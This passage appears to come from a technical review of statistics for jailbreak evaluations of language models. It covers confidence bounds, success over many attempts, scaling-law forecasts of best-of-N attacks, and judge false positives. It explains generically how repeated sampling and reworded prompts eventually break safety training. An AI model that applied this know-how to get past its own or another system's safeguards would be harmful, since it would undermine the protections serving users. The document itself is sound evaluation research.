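For 100 answers the bound is 2.95 percent, and $3/M$ is a good approximation for larger samples. If $p$ were at that bound, 50 attempts would succeed with probability $1 - 0.05^{1/2}$, or about 78 percent. So after 100 harmless answers, the tester still can't rule out that the prompt would probably work for someone who tries it 50 times. To be equally confident that 50 attempts have at most a 5 percent chance of success, the tester would need about 2,900 answers, all harmless.

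Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use this bound as a guarantee about a model's outputs. For any number of successes it is

$$p_{\text{upper}} = B(1-\alpha;\ k+1,\ M-k)$$

where $B(q; a, b)$ is the $q$-quantile of a beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. A two-sided interval also has a lower bound. With 2 harmful answers in 100, it runs from 0.24 to 7.0 percent. The chance of success in 10 attempts could then be anything from 2.4 to 52 percent. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly here. Its lower limit is negative for 2 successes in 100, and its interval for 0 successes has no width at all.

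Each bound applies to one prompt. If a tester samples 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and none are harmful, every $p$ has an upper bound of 2.95 percent, but a few of the 100 bounds could be wrong. To be 95 percent sure that they all hold, the tester can compute each one at 99.95 percent confidence, which raises the bound to 7.3 percent. The upper bound on the average $p$ over the same prompts is only 0.03 percent, because all 10,000 answers count toward it. Even with an average that low, one prompt could have a $p$ of 3 percent if the other 99 were at zero.

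If the judge gives graded scores, Scholten and colleagues bound the chance that the next answer's score $S$ exceeds a level $x$:

$$P(S > x) \le \frac{\#\{\text{answers scoring above } x\}}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2M}}$$

At 95 percent confidence, the added margin is 12 percentage points for 100 answers and 3.8 for 1,024. This bound is much looser than Clopper-Pearson, but it holds for every severity level at once, so a tester may choose the level after seeing the scores. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice if the tester fixed the level beforehand.

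Upper bounds are easy to misread as evidence of harm. Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten them, but sampling still produced correct answers, and for 38 percent of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10 percent. A bound above 10 percent doesn't by itself show that anything leaked, because 28 answers with no leaks would also produce one. Readers need $k$ and $M$ to tell whether a high bound comes from leaks or from a small sample.

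The guarantee also covers only the tested prompt, so a bound of 3 percent for one wording of a request does not apply to another wording. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the analysis to inputs within a certain number of edits of the original.

### Success in N attempts from M stored answers

A tester who has stored $M$ answers can estimate the chance of success for any smaller number of attempts $N$ without running the model again. Pick $N$ of the stored answers at random, without replacement. There are $\binom{M}{N}$ possible selections, and $\binom{M-k}{N}$ of them contain none of the $k$ harmful answers. The share with at least one harmful answer is therefore

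$$1 - \frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

If fewer than $N$ of the stored answers are harmless, every selection contains a harmful one and the estimate is 1. For $M = 100$, $k = 2$ and $N = 10$, the formula gives

$$1 - \frac{90 \times 89}{100 \times 99} = 19.1\%$$

Inserting $k/M = 0.02$ into $1-(1-p)^N$ gives 18.3 percent instead. The first estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages exactly $1-(1-p)^N$ over many repetitions of the test, because any $N$ of $M$ independent answers are themselves $N$ independent answers. The second is too low on average because $(1-p)^N$ curves upward. When $k/M$ underestimates $p$, it raises the estimated chance of failure by more than an equally large overestimate would lower it.

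The bias grows as $N$ approaches $M$. For a request with $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 percent. With 100 stored answers, substituting $k/M$ for $p$ gives an estimate of 47 percent on average, mainly because about a third of such tests find no harmful answer and so give an estimate of zero. The selection formula averages 63 percent, but with $N = M$ it can only return 0 or 1 for a single request, so it is reliable only as an average over many requests.

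*Depth, Not Breadth* reports ASR@N this way, averaging the formula's results over 100 requests with 100 answers each. Researchers have used the same estimator since 2021 to test models on programming problems.

The formula requires all $M$ answers, including those after the first success. Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling each request once it succeeded, then shuffled the recorded attempts to estimate success at smaller budgets. This saves a lot of computation but overestimates early success. If $p$ is 0.01, the first success takes 100 attempts on average but sometimes only 5 or 10, and shuffling such a short record often puts the success first. The shuffled records would show success on the first attempt about 4.7 percent of the time instead of 1 percent.

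### When stored answers are not separate attempts

Counting selections only makes sense if the stored answers were sampled separately. If a tester sends one fixed prompt 100 times to a model that uses deterministic greedy decoding, all 100 answers are the same, so $k$ is either 0 or 100 and the estimated success rate is the same for every $N$. If $k = 0$, the tester could report that $p$ is below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the test contains only one observation, and it describes greedy decoding rather than what a user would get under sampling.

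*Depth, Not Breadth* found this fault in its own experiment. One of its attacks produced the same prompt every time, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the answers differed only through small numerical variations caused by batching. Reading the answers didn't reveal the fault, because each was a genuine response from the model. The paper then reran the whole experiment at temperature 1 for all attacks.

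As a check, they recommend counting the different answers to each request, dividing by the number of draws and taking the median over requests. In their corrected experiment, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests. A low value should prompt an inspection but doesn't prove a fault, since a filter that blocks a prompt may return the same refusal every time. Greedy answers can also vary in wording between runs, as they did in Larsen's tests, so a high value doesn't prove that the draws were independent. Testers should also check the temperature and seeds in the log.

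Answers can also be partly independent. Suppose an attacker rewords a request at random, and half of the rewordings have $p = 0.2$ while the others never work. Ten rewordings with one answer each succeed 65 percent of the time. One rewording with ten answers succeeds only 45 percent of the time, because half the time the attacker is repeating a useless prompt. *Escaping Alignment* proves that, in general, several answers to one reworded prompt are never more likely to succeed than the same number of answers to separately reworded prompts. A tester therefore can't use stored answers from one design to estimate success under the other without keeping track of which answers share a prompt.

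### Intervals for a whole test set

An ASR for a test set has two sources of random error. The model could have given other answers, and the people who built the test set could have chosen other requests. An interval that reflects only the first source applies only to the requests in the test set, while most readers want to know about harmful requests in general.

The choice of requests can cause more error than the randomness of the answers. In the earlier example, with 80 requests at $p = 0$, 15 at 0.02 and 5 at 0.6, ASR@50 is 14.5 percent. With 50 answers per request, the randomness of the answers produces a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the requests are a random sample from a larger population with the same mix, their selection adds a standard error of 3.0 points. Drawing thousands of answers per request would nearly eliminate the first error but would not reduce the second,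 so the 95 percent interval would still extend about 6 points on each side of the estimate.

Bootstrapping can account for variation in both the requests and the sampled answers. The tester draws 100 requests from the test set with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn request, the tester draws $M$ of its stored answers with replacement. The tester then recomputes the attack success rate (ASR) from these answers. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the recomputed values form the 95 percent confidence interval.

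*Depth, Not Breadth* resamples requests and answers in this way. Its main result for Llama 3.1 8B is an ASR@100 of 67 percent, with an interval from 51 to 70 percent. The interval is lopsided, probably because the paper uses all 100 stored answers to estimate success in 100 attempts. A request with one harmful answer loses it in 37 percent of resamples and then counts as a failure, while a request with none can never gain one. Storing several times as many answers as the largest $N$ would reduce this effect.

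In the plots by Hughes and colleagues, the error bars come from reshuffling the attempts on a fixed set of 159 requests. At the full budget, every shuffle contains the same attempts, so the error bars have zero width. Yet at a success rate of 78 percent, the choice of requests alone implies a margin of error of about 6 points each way. Resampling only the answers is appropriate when the question concerns a fixed set of requests, as in a regression test between two versions of a model.

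### Why success rises slowly across a test set

Neither the selection formula nor the bootstrap can estimate success for more attempts than the tester has stored. To predict success in 10,000 attempts from 100 answers per request, the tester needs a model of how $p$ varies between requests.

For a single request, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially with $N$. Across a test set, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded usually falls much more slowly. Suppose half the requests have $p = 0.1$, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on.

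| Attempts | One request with $p = 0.01$: chance that all attempts fail | Mixed requests: share that have not yet succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 8% |

After $N$ attempts, nearly all requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ have succeeded, and nearly all those with $p$ well below it have not. Each tenfold increase in $N$ therefore removes one more group, which in this population halves the number of requests that have not yet succeeded. Their share is roughly proportional to $N^{-0.3}$, a power law, even though each request follows the exponential formula.

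The exponent depends on how many requests have a very small $p$. Easy requests succeed early and have no effect on the curve after that. A forecast for a large budget therefore depends on the hardest requests, for which a small test finds few or no successes.

### A power law fitted to the curve

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law directly to the measured success rates, without modelling the distribution of $p$. Their formula is

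$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = a N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. When the ASR is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests that have not succeeded, so the formula behaves like the power law in the table. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they measured 41 percent after 100 attempts and 78 percent after 10,000. A curve through these two points has $b$ of about 0.28 and implies 62 percent at 1,000.

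They tested the method by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the final success rate. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text prompts (10,000 attempts), 6.3 for images (7,200 attempts) and 2.5 for audio (7,200 attempts).

The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable, and in a safety test an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. On GPT-4o, success rose slightly faster than a power law. Shuffling the attempts may have contributed to the low forecasts, since a curve that starts too high looks flatter than it is.

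The formula also always approaches 100 percent as attempts increase, so it fails if some requests can never succeed. The earlier example had 80 such requests. There, a power law for the share of requests not yet broken that matches the true rates at 50 and 100 attempts predicts 38 percent success at 10,000 attempts, but the true rate is 20 percent.

### The beta-binomial model

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* derives a power law from an assumption about the requests. It treats their success probabilities as draws from a beta distribution, with density

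$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the distribution's two parameters, and $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The expected share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution:

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

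The integral is easy because $(1-p)^N$ only adds $N$ to the exponent of $(1-p)$. The last step uses a standard approximation for the gamma function $\Gamma$ when $N$ is large. A smaller $\alpha$ puts more requests close to $p = 0$, so the share of surviving requests falls more slowly. The paper's remark that a small $\alpha$ means rapidly growing risk contradicts this formula.

To fit the model, the researchers choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts $k_i$ most likely, by maximizing

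$$\prod_i \frac{B(k_i+\alpha,\ M-k_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Under this fit, a request with no successes in 100 answers probably has a small $p$, but not necessarily zero. Their preferred forecast then starts from the measured ASR@M and uses only $\alpha$:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1-\text{ASR@}M)\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if ASR@100 is 74 percent and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 90 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take roughly 6,000 attempts. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 instead, reaching 95 percent would take almost 400,000 attempts. A small error in $\alpha$ therefore affects the number of attempts needed far more than the success rate.

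The researchers tested the forecast on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted success in 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. Inserting each $k_i/M$ into $1-(1-p)^N$ gave an average error of 12.04 points, since the formula then gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts zero chance of ever succeeding.

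The average error makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because the true rate was above 97 percent in six of the twelve combinations, and most rising curves would come close to that. The beta-binomial method is still much more accurate in the other six, with an average error of 2.5 points against 17 for the simple method. Its worst forecast was 82.5 percent for a true rate of 88.6 percent. Using only 40 of the requests raised the average error to 2.9 points.

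The paper's confidence interval includes the uncertainty in $\alpha$ but not the sampling error in the measured ASR@M. With 159 requests and a rate of 70 percent, that measurement has a standard error of up to 3.6 points, so the interval will often be too narrow. Resampling the requests and refitting the model each time would account for both sources of error.

A beta distribution puts no requests at exactly $p = 0$, so the basic model has the same problem with unbreakable requests as the power law. The paper extends the model by adding a share $\pi$ of requests that never succeed, so ASR@N levels off at $1-\pi$. But $\pi$ is hard to estimate. In a test with 100 answers per request, a request with $p = 0.00001$ looks the same as one with $p = 0$, though the first would probably succeed in 100,000 attempts. A tester can't tell from the data which model's forecast is right, and should report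 both if they differ much.

### The trap model and the changing exponent

*Escaping Alignment*, from September 2026, disputes that the exponent is fixed. Its model comes from the physics of glasses, where a particle sits in a trap until random thermal motion carries it over a barrier. Each reworded version of a request has a success probability of

$$p = e^{-A - H/\tau}$$

capped at 1, where $\tau$ is the temperature. $A$ is a barrier that belongs to the request, and $H$ is an extra barrier that depends on the wording. Across requests, $A$ follows a normal distribution. For each request, $H$ follows an exponential distribution over wordings, whose rate also varies between requests. Five numbers describe the whole model, two for the average and spread of $A$, two for those of the logarithm of the rate, and one for the correlation between them.

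If every attempt uses a new wording and gets one answer, only the average $p$ for each request matters. Its logarithm is roughly normal across requests, with mean $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Compared with a beta distribution, this log-normal distribution has far fewer requests with an extremely small $p$, so the hard requests run out faster. At large $N$, the exponent is approximately

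$$\frac{\ln N - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

and keeps growing. With the values the paper fitted for Qwen2.5 7B ($\mu = 4.40$, $\sigma = 1.76$), its fuller formula gives an exponent of 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. Near 100 attempts, a tenfold increase in the budget would leave about a third of the unbroken requests, but near 10,000 it would leave only about 3 percent. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts would therefore predict too little success later.

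The measured exponents also grew with the number of attempts. For Qwen2.5 3B, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, after which the share of unbroken requests fell exponentially. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* had earlier reported a change from a power law to exponential behaviour.

*Escaping Alignment* attributes this late exponential phase to the finite size of the test set. Once every request except the one with the smallest $p$ has almost certainly succeeded, the share of unbroken requests follows that one request's curve, $(1-p)^N$ divided by the number of requests. In the mixed population from the table, this share halves between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts. In a test set of 15 requests from that population, with 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the first four groups, it would fall from 2.5 percent to practically zero over the same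 range.

The researcher, Marco Biroli, tested this explanation by computing the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset's curve followed the fitted law at first and then became exponential, with the change coming later for larger subsets. This is good evidence for the explanation on these data, but it doesn't rule out a real change in behaviour on other models. Biroli claims only that the reported exponential phase is consistent with a limited test set. A steep final drop isn't safe to extrapolate, because it may depend on a single request.

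Using data from the first 100 attempts, the trap model forecast success at 10,000 attempts more accurately than the alternatives. Its forecast of the share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of 1.2 for both Qwen models. The beta-binomial model was off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. The simple power law was off by factors of 1.4 to 20 across three sets of judge labels.

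The advantage can be tiny when measured in ASR. On the smaller model, the trap and beta-binomial forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and their accuracy differed only once fewer than one request in a thousand remained unbroken. At that point, halving the unbroken share raises ASR only from 99.9 to 99.95 percent. The advantage matters more for estimating how many attempts it takes to break the hardest requests.

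For rare harm, the two-outcome formula from the section on decoding settings implies that changing the temperature from 1 to $\tau$ turns $p$ into $p^{1/\tau}$. In tests on Qwen2.5 3B at four other temperatures, this rule overstated the effect of both raising and lowering the temperature. The trap model, in which temperature changes only the $H$ part of the barrier, reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5. With that model's average $A$ of 1.81, a wording with $p = 0.01$ at temperature 1 would have $p = 0.025$ at 1.5, compared with 0.046 under the simpler rule. Forecasts to other temperatures have been tested only this once, on 100 requests.

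The model covers attempts that use independent random changes to the prompt, not attacks that learn from earlier failures, such as GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR. Most of the experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which a user of a commercial service can't do. All the language models tested had 9 billion parameters or fewer. The fitted values depend heavily on the judge, since human reviewers in the paper's audit found that most answers flagged by the main judge weren't harmful.

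Fitting each request separately meant dropping those with fewer than three successes. For Llama 3.1 8B, this removed 20 of 100 requests and raised the typical success probability from about 6 to 13 percent. With any method, requests without successes need to stay in the data because they are evidence that their $p$ is small.

### The most dangerous prompts among many

A developer about to release a model has a different forecasting problem. Users will send far more prompts than any test contains, and a few of those prompts may be much more dangerous than anything in the test. This risk depends on the largest values of $p$, whereas forecasting ASR@N for a fixed set of requests depends on the smallest. Evidence that a distribution fits the small values well is therefore not evidence that it fits the large ones.

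Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the largest $p$ among $D$ prompts from a much smaller sample of the same kind of prompts. They define $Q(D)$ as the value of $p$ that only one prompt in $D$ exceeds, so $Q(100)$ marks the top 1 percent. They transform each probability into a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

For many distributions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line for high scores. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/D$ and solving for $p$ gives

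$$-\log Q(D) = C\,D^{-c}$$

with constants $C$ and $c$ from the fitted line. Suppose $p$ is one in a million at the top 1 percent of prompts and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1 percent. Each tenfold increase in $D$ then reduces $-\log Q$ by a third. The forecast is 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5 percent for the worst of a million, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 would have looked dangerous.

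The same fit can estimate the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the $D$ prompts once. This chance is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, and it can be high even if every $p_i$ is small. If 100,000 prompts each have a $p_i$ of one in 100,000, the chance is 63 percent.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used prompts that a language model had written to obtain instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models and their untuned versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method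 that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten.

These tests mostly concerned the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute from token probabilities but much smaller than $p$. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those containing a keyword. Their predictions of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50 percent three times out of four. That is accurate enough for an early warning but not for certifying a model as safe.

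Sampling takes a lot of compute here because most prompts never produce a harmful answer, and a prompt with $k = 0$ has no usable score. Since only the ten highest scores matter, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among them. On an open-weight model, bounded continuation analysis could help choose which prompts to sample further.

Because the line is fitted to only ten prompts, a different test set can produce a noticeably different line. A small test set may also not reach the part of the distribution where the points fall on a straight line. In an experiment on choosing between two models for writing test prompts, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they reached. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while a popular service receives billions.

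Even a perfectly fitted forecast fails if later prompts come from a different source than the test prompts. Attackers change their prompts after seeing what the model refuses, and users find new uses for a product. Jones and colleagues didn't test either case. They propose refitting the forecast on real traffic after release. This would bring the sample closer to what users send, but the forecast would include a new kind of attack only after someone had started using it.

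## Keeping judge errors from counting as successes

The estimates and forecasts above mostly treat the judge's verdicts as correct, but judges mislabel both harmless and harmful answers. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that a judge labels harmful, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful answers that it catches. A low false-positive rate has little effect when a tester reads one answer per request, but false positives can account for most of the measured successes when a request counts as a success if any one of many answers is labeled harmful.

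### How false positives add up

Suppose a model gives only harmless answers to a request, and the judge wrongly flags each one with probability $f$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false success among $N$ answers is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

Taking the best of many answers also selects the judge's mistakes. If a judge has a false-positive rate of 1 percent and its errors are independent, 100 harmless answers produce at least one false success 63 percent of the time. This probability comes from the formula for success in $N$ attempts, with the judge's false-positive rate in place of $p$.

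| False-positive rate | 1 answer | 10 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

To keep the chance of at least one false success among 100 harmless answers below 5 percent, the judge could mislabel only about one harmless answer in 2,000. To establish an error rate that low with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need to run the judge on nearly 6,000 harmless answers and find no errors.

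In practice, a judge's errors often cluster because it tends to misread the same kind of answer each time. Suppose the average false-positive rate is still 1 percent, but all the errors fall on one request in ten, where the rate is 10 percent. With 100 answers per request, only about 10 percent of harmless requests then count as successes, instead of 63 percent when errors are spread evenly. If the judge is always wrong on one request in a hundred and never on the others, the share stays at 1 percent for any $N$.

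For a given average error rate, clustering therefore reduces the inflation of ASR@N. It also makes the remaining false successes harder to recognise, because a request with 30 positives looks much more convincing than a request with one, even if the judge made the same mistake 30 times.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

For one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the link between the true success rate $\alpha$ and the rate a tester should expect to observe:

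$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. The first term counts the harmful answers the judge catches, and the second counts the harmless ones it wrongly flags.

Two equally safe models can get different scores from the same judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models give harmful answers half the time and the judge labels 80 percent of each model's answers correctly, but the expected ASR is 46 percent for one model and 60 percent for the other. These figures imply that, in every 100 answers from the first model, the judge misses 12 harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones. For the second model, it misses 5 and wrongly flags 15. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, even though missing harmful answers lowers the ASR and flagging harmless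 ones raises it.

Judges' error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges, one based on rules and the other on GPT-4, often mistook a distinctive kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made such errors on other models. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that jailbreak studies seldom report a judge's performance separately for each model.

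A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the earlier example of 100 requests, the true single-sample ASR is 3.3 percent and the true ASR@50 is 14.5 percent. Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, with independent errors. The observed single-sample ASR is then 3.9 percent, and the correction brings it back to 3.3 percent. If the tester's estimate of the false-positive rate is half a percentage point too low or too high, the corrected value becomes 3.8 or 2.8 percent.

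With the same judge, the measured ASR@50 would be about 48 percent. This figure comes from replacing each request's $p$ with the chance that the judge flags an answer, $0.9p + 0.01(1-p)$, in the usual formula for 50 attempts. About 32 of the 48 successes come from the 80 requests that never produce a harmful answer. A judge that is accurate enough when each request gets one answer can therefore more than triple the measured rate when each gets fifty.

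Missed harm matters less with repeated answers, because the judge needs to flag only one harmful answer. If $p$ is 0.1 and the judge independently misses half of all harmful answers, it still flags at least one among 50 with a probability of 92 percent. A strict judge is therefore often the better choice for large $N$, though it can understate success when harm is rare. At $p = 0.02$, missing half the harmful answers lowers the measured chance of success over 50 answers from 64 to 39 percent.

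### One hundred answers to unchanged requests

When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of their 50 unchanged requests, the success rate depended heavily on the scoring method.

| Scoring method | What counts as a success | Requests with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | An answer with none of the listed refusal phrases | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A risk score above 0.5 for the answer a separate scorer picked | 80% |
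| Qwen3-30B as judge | A score above 0.5 for a specific and convincing answer | 50% |
| Informal manual review | The reviewer's own view of success | about 42% |

Keyword matching's 100 percent success rate with many answers per request is compatible with its 0 percent rate with one. If 5 percent of answers lacked every listed phrase, a single pass over 50 requests would find no such answer about 8 percent of the time, while 100 answers to one request would include at least one 99 percent of the time. The 100 percent rate requires only one such answer per request. Some of the answers the researchers read were incoherent text containing words from the request.

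The Qwen3 judge follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT. It decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The combined score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

so a non-refusal needs ratings that add up to at least 7. The instructions treat an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, which should exclude most gibberish. They also tell the judge to choose the higher rating when unsure. With 100 answers per request, that leniency gives borderline answers 100 chances to pass.

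Nguyen and colleagues leave open two explanations for the extra successes. Safety training may only make harmful answers unlikely, so that more sampling eventually reveals them. Or sampling itself may create the extra successes, for example by yielding more incoherent answers that the judge counts as successes. Based on the results of 42 and 50 percent, they suspect the first explanation is at least partly right, but they call this a hypothesis.

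The two readings probably apply to different requests. The second fits better for the roughly 29 requests where keyword matching found a success and the reviewer did not. For the other 21 or so, the reviewer found answers that seemed successful, which supports the first. But the review had no written criteria, and its high agreement with the Qwen3 judge was measured only on requests the judge had counted as successes, so it can't show how many successes the judge missed. A blind review with a separate label for incoherent answers would settle most of the question.

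### Two judges against a human reader

*Escaping Alignment*, the paper that proposed the trap model, includes such a blind review. Marco Biroli ran 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests on Qwen2.5 3B, with one answer to each. Two judges labelled all four million answers: Granite Guardian, a safety model with 2 billion parameters, and the judge trained for HarmBench. Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand and set aside 37 as unsure. An answer counted as harmful if it gave the requested content, even partially or in a degraded form.

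| Judges' verdicts | Answers in the run | Harmful among those labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite positive, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite positive, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only the HarmBench judge positive | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Both negative | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After weighting each group by its size, Biroli estimated that Granite's precision, the share of its positives that were harmful, was 14 percent, compared with 79 percent for the HarmBench judge. But of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, Granite flagged 85 percent and the HarmBench judge only 30 percent. The HarmBench judge alone would therefore have missed most of the harmful answers that Granite flagged.

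Three of the 96 answers reviewed for the last row were harmful. That share is small, but the group is so large that it would imply about 119,000 harmful answers, around four times as many as the two judges flagged correctly. The 95 percent interval for the share runs from 1 to 9 percent, and even 1 percent would mean about 38,000 harmful answers. Neither judge's true-positive rate is really known, and a review that covers only positives can't estimate it.

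The low precision matters most for the hardest requests. On the 20 hardest, Granite flagged about 1.4 percent of answers, and nearly all the answers that only Granite flagged were harmless. At that rate, 100 attempts on one of these requests would have about a 75 percent chance of producing at least one recorded success. Under Granite, even the hardest of the 400 requests had a recorded success after roughly 110 attempts. Under the HarmBench judge, five requests had no success in 10,000 attempts, and 39 had none when Biroli required both judges to agree.

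The errors also varied between requests, and a statistical correction missed most of them. When Biroli added a single false-positive rate for all requests to the trap model, the best fit was about 0.3 percent, but the hand labels imply nearly 4 percent. A uniform rate in such a model can't exceed the lowest rate of positives on any request. It therefore captures only the errors common to all requests, so statistical fitting can't replace reading the answers.

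This was one person's audit of one small model, and the attack added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. Granite's precision might be higher on ordinary answers.

### Why the gain from fifty answers survived

Beyer and colleagues checked whether judge errors explained the increase in their measured success rate from about 18 percent with one answer per request to 40 percent with fifty. They hand-labelled 400 answers that StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. The judge was correct on 59 percent of the positives from greedy decoding, and on 54 percent of the positives from requests where only one sampled answer was scored as harmful. They chose those requests because a single judge error is enough to count one as a success.

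For one answer, the correction multiplies the ASR by 0.59. For fifty, it asks how likely it is that at least one of a request's positives is correct. If a request has $m$ positives, each correct with probability $v$, that chance is

$$1-(1-v)^m$$

With $v = 0.54$, the probability that at least one positive is a real success is 54 percent for one positive, 79 percent for two and 98 percent for five. Most successful requests had several positives among their fifty answers, so the correction barely changed their scores. Averaged over the twenty combinations of attack and model, it lowers the published ASR@50 from 39.7 to 38.2 percent.

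The corrected one-answer rates do not match the method described in the text. They average about 14 percent, roughly 0.79 times the uncorrected rates, whereas multiplying by 0.59 as described would give about 10 percent. (The 14 percent average treats one printed value of 0.9 as 0.09, since the uncorrected value is 0.12.) The gap between one and fifty answers is 22 points before correction, 24 with the published corrected values, and 28 with the described method.

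The result assumes that errors are independent within a request. If the judge mislabels a certain kind of answer every time, ten positives may all be wrong. The labels give some reason to suspect such repeated errors. If errors were independent, greedy positives should be much more reliable than lone positives, because they come mostly from requests where harm is common. Their precision is only 59 percent, against 54 percent for lone positives, which suggests that StrongREJECT repeatedly accepts some kinds of harmless answer. Beyer and colleagues also found a cluster of compliant but irrelevant or incomplete answers with scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the threshold for success, where a small scoring error creates a false positive.

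For a rough estimate, suppose the positives are all correct for 54 percent of requests and all wrong for the rest. ASR@50 would then be about 21 percent, still about twice the 10 percent for one answer. Judge errors could therefore explain part of the measured gap, but probably not all of it.

The correction also applies the same precision to every attack and model. It ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, which is why Beyer and colleagues call the corrected rates a conservative lower bound. But if the judge's errors are clustered, the true ASR@50 could be lower than their estimate.

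### When a judge contradicts itself

A language model judge can give different verdicts on the same text. This accounts for at least 9 of the 81 verdict flips that Larsen found in greedy runs of Qwen 2.5 7B, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. About 154 requests had five identical answers, so if all 9 cases come from that group, the judge gave inconsistent verdicts on roughly 6 percent of them. It may also have been inconsistent on answers whose wording varied slightly, but there it is hard to tell whether the judge or the wording caused the flip.

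A judge that gives different verdicts on the same answer can produce false successes even when the model's output never changes. If a judge flags a harmless answer 5 percent of the time, judging 100 copies of it separately will produce at least one positive 99 percent of the time. Testers can avoid this by judging each distinct answer once and reusing the verdict. Judging a sample of answers several times each will show how often the verdicts change, but not whether they are correct, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

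Different judges disagree more often. Larsen compared the labels that two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, gave to answers from the two models both had judged. The labels matched for 89.1 percent of answers. Most answers were refusals, so the judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.62.

### A procedure for checking the verdicts

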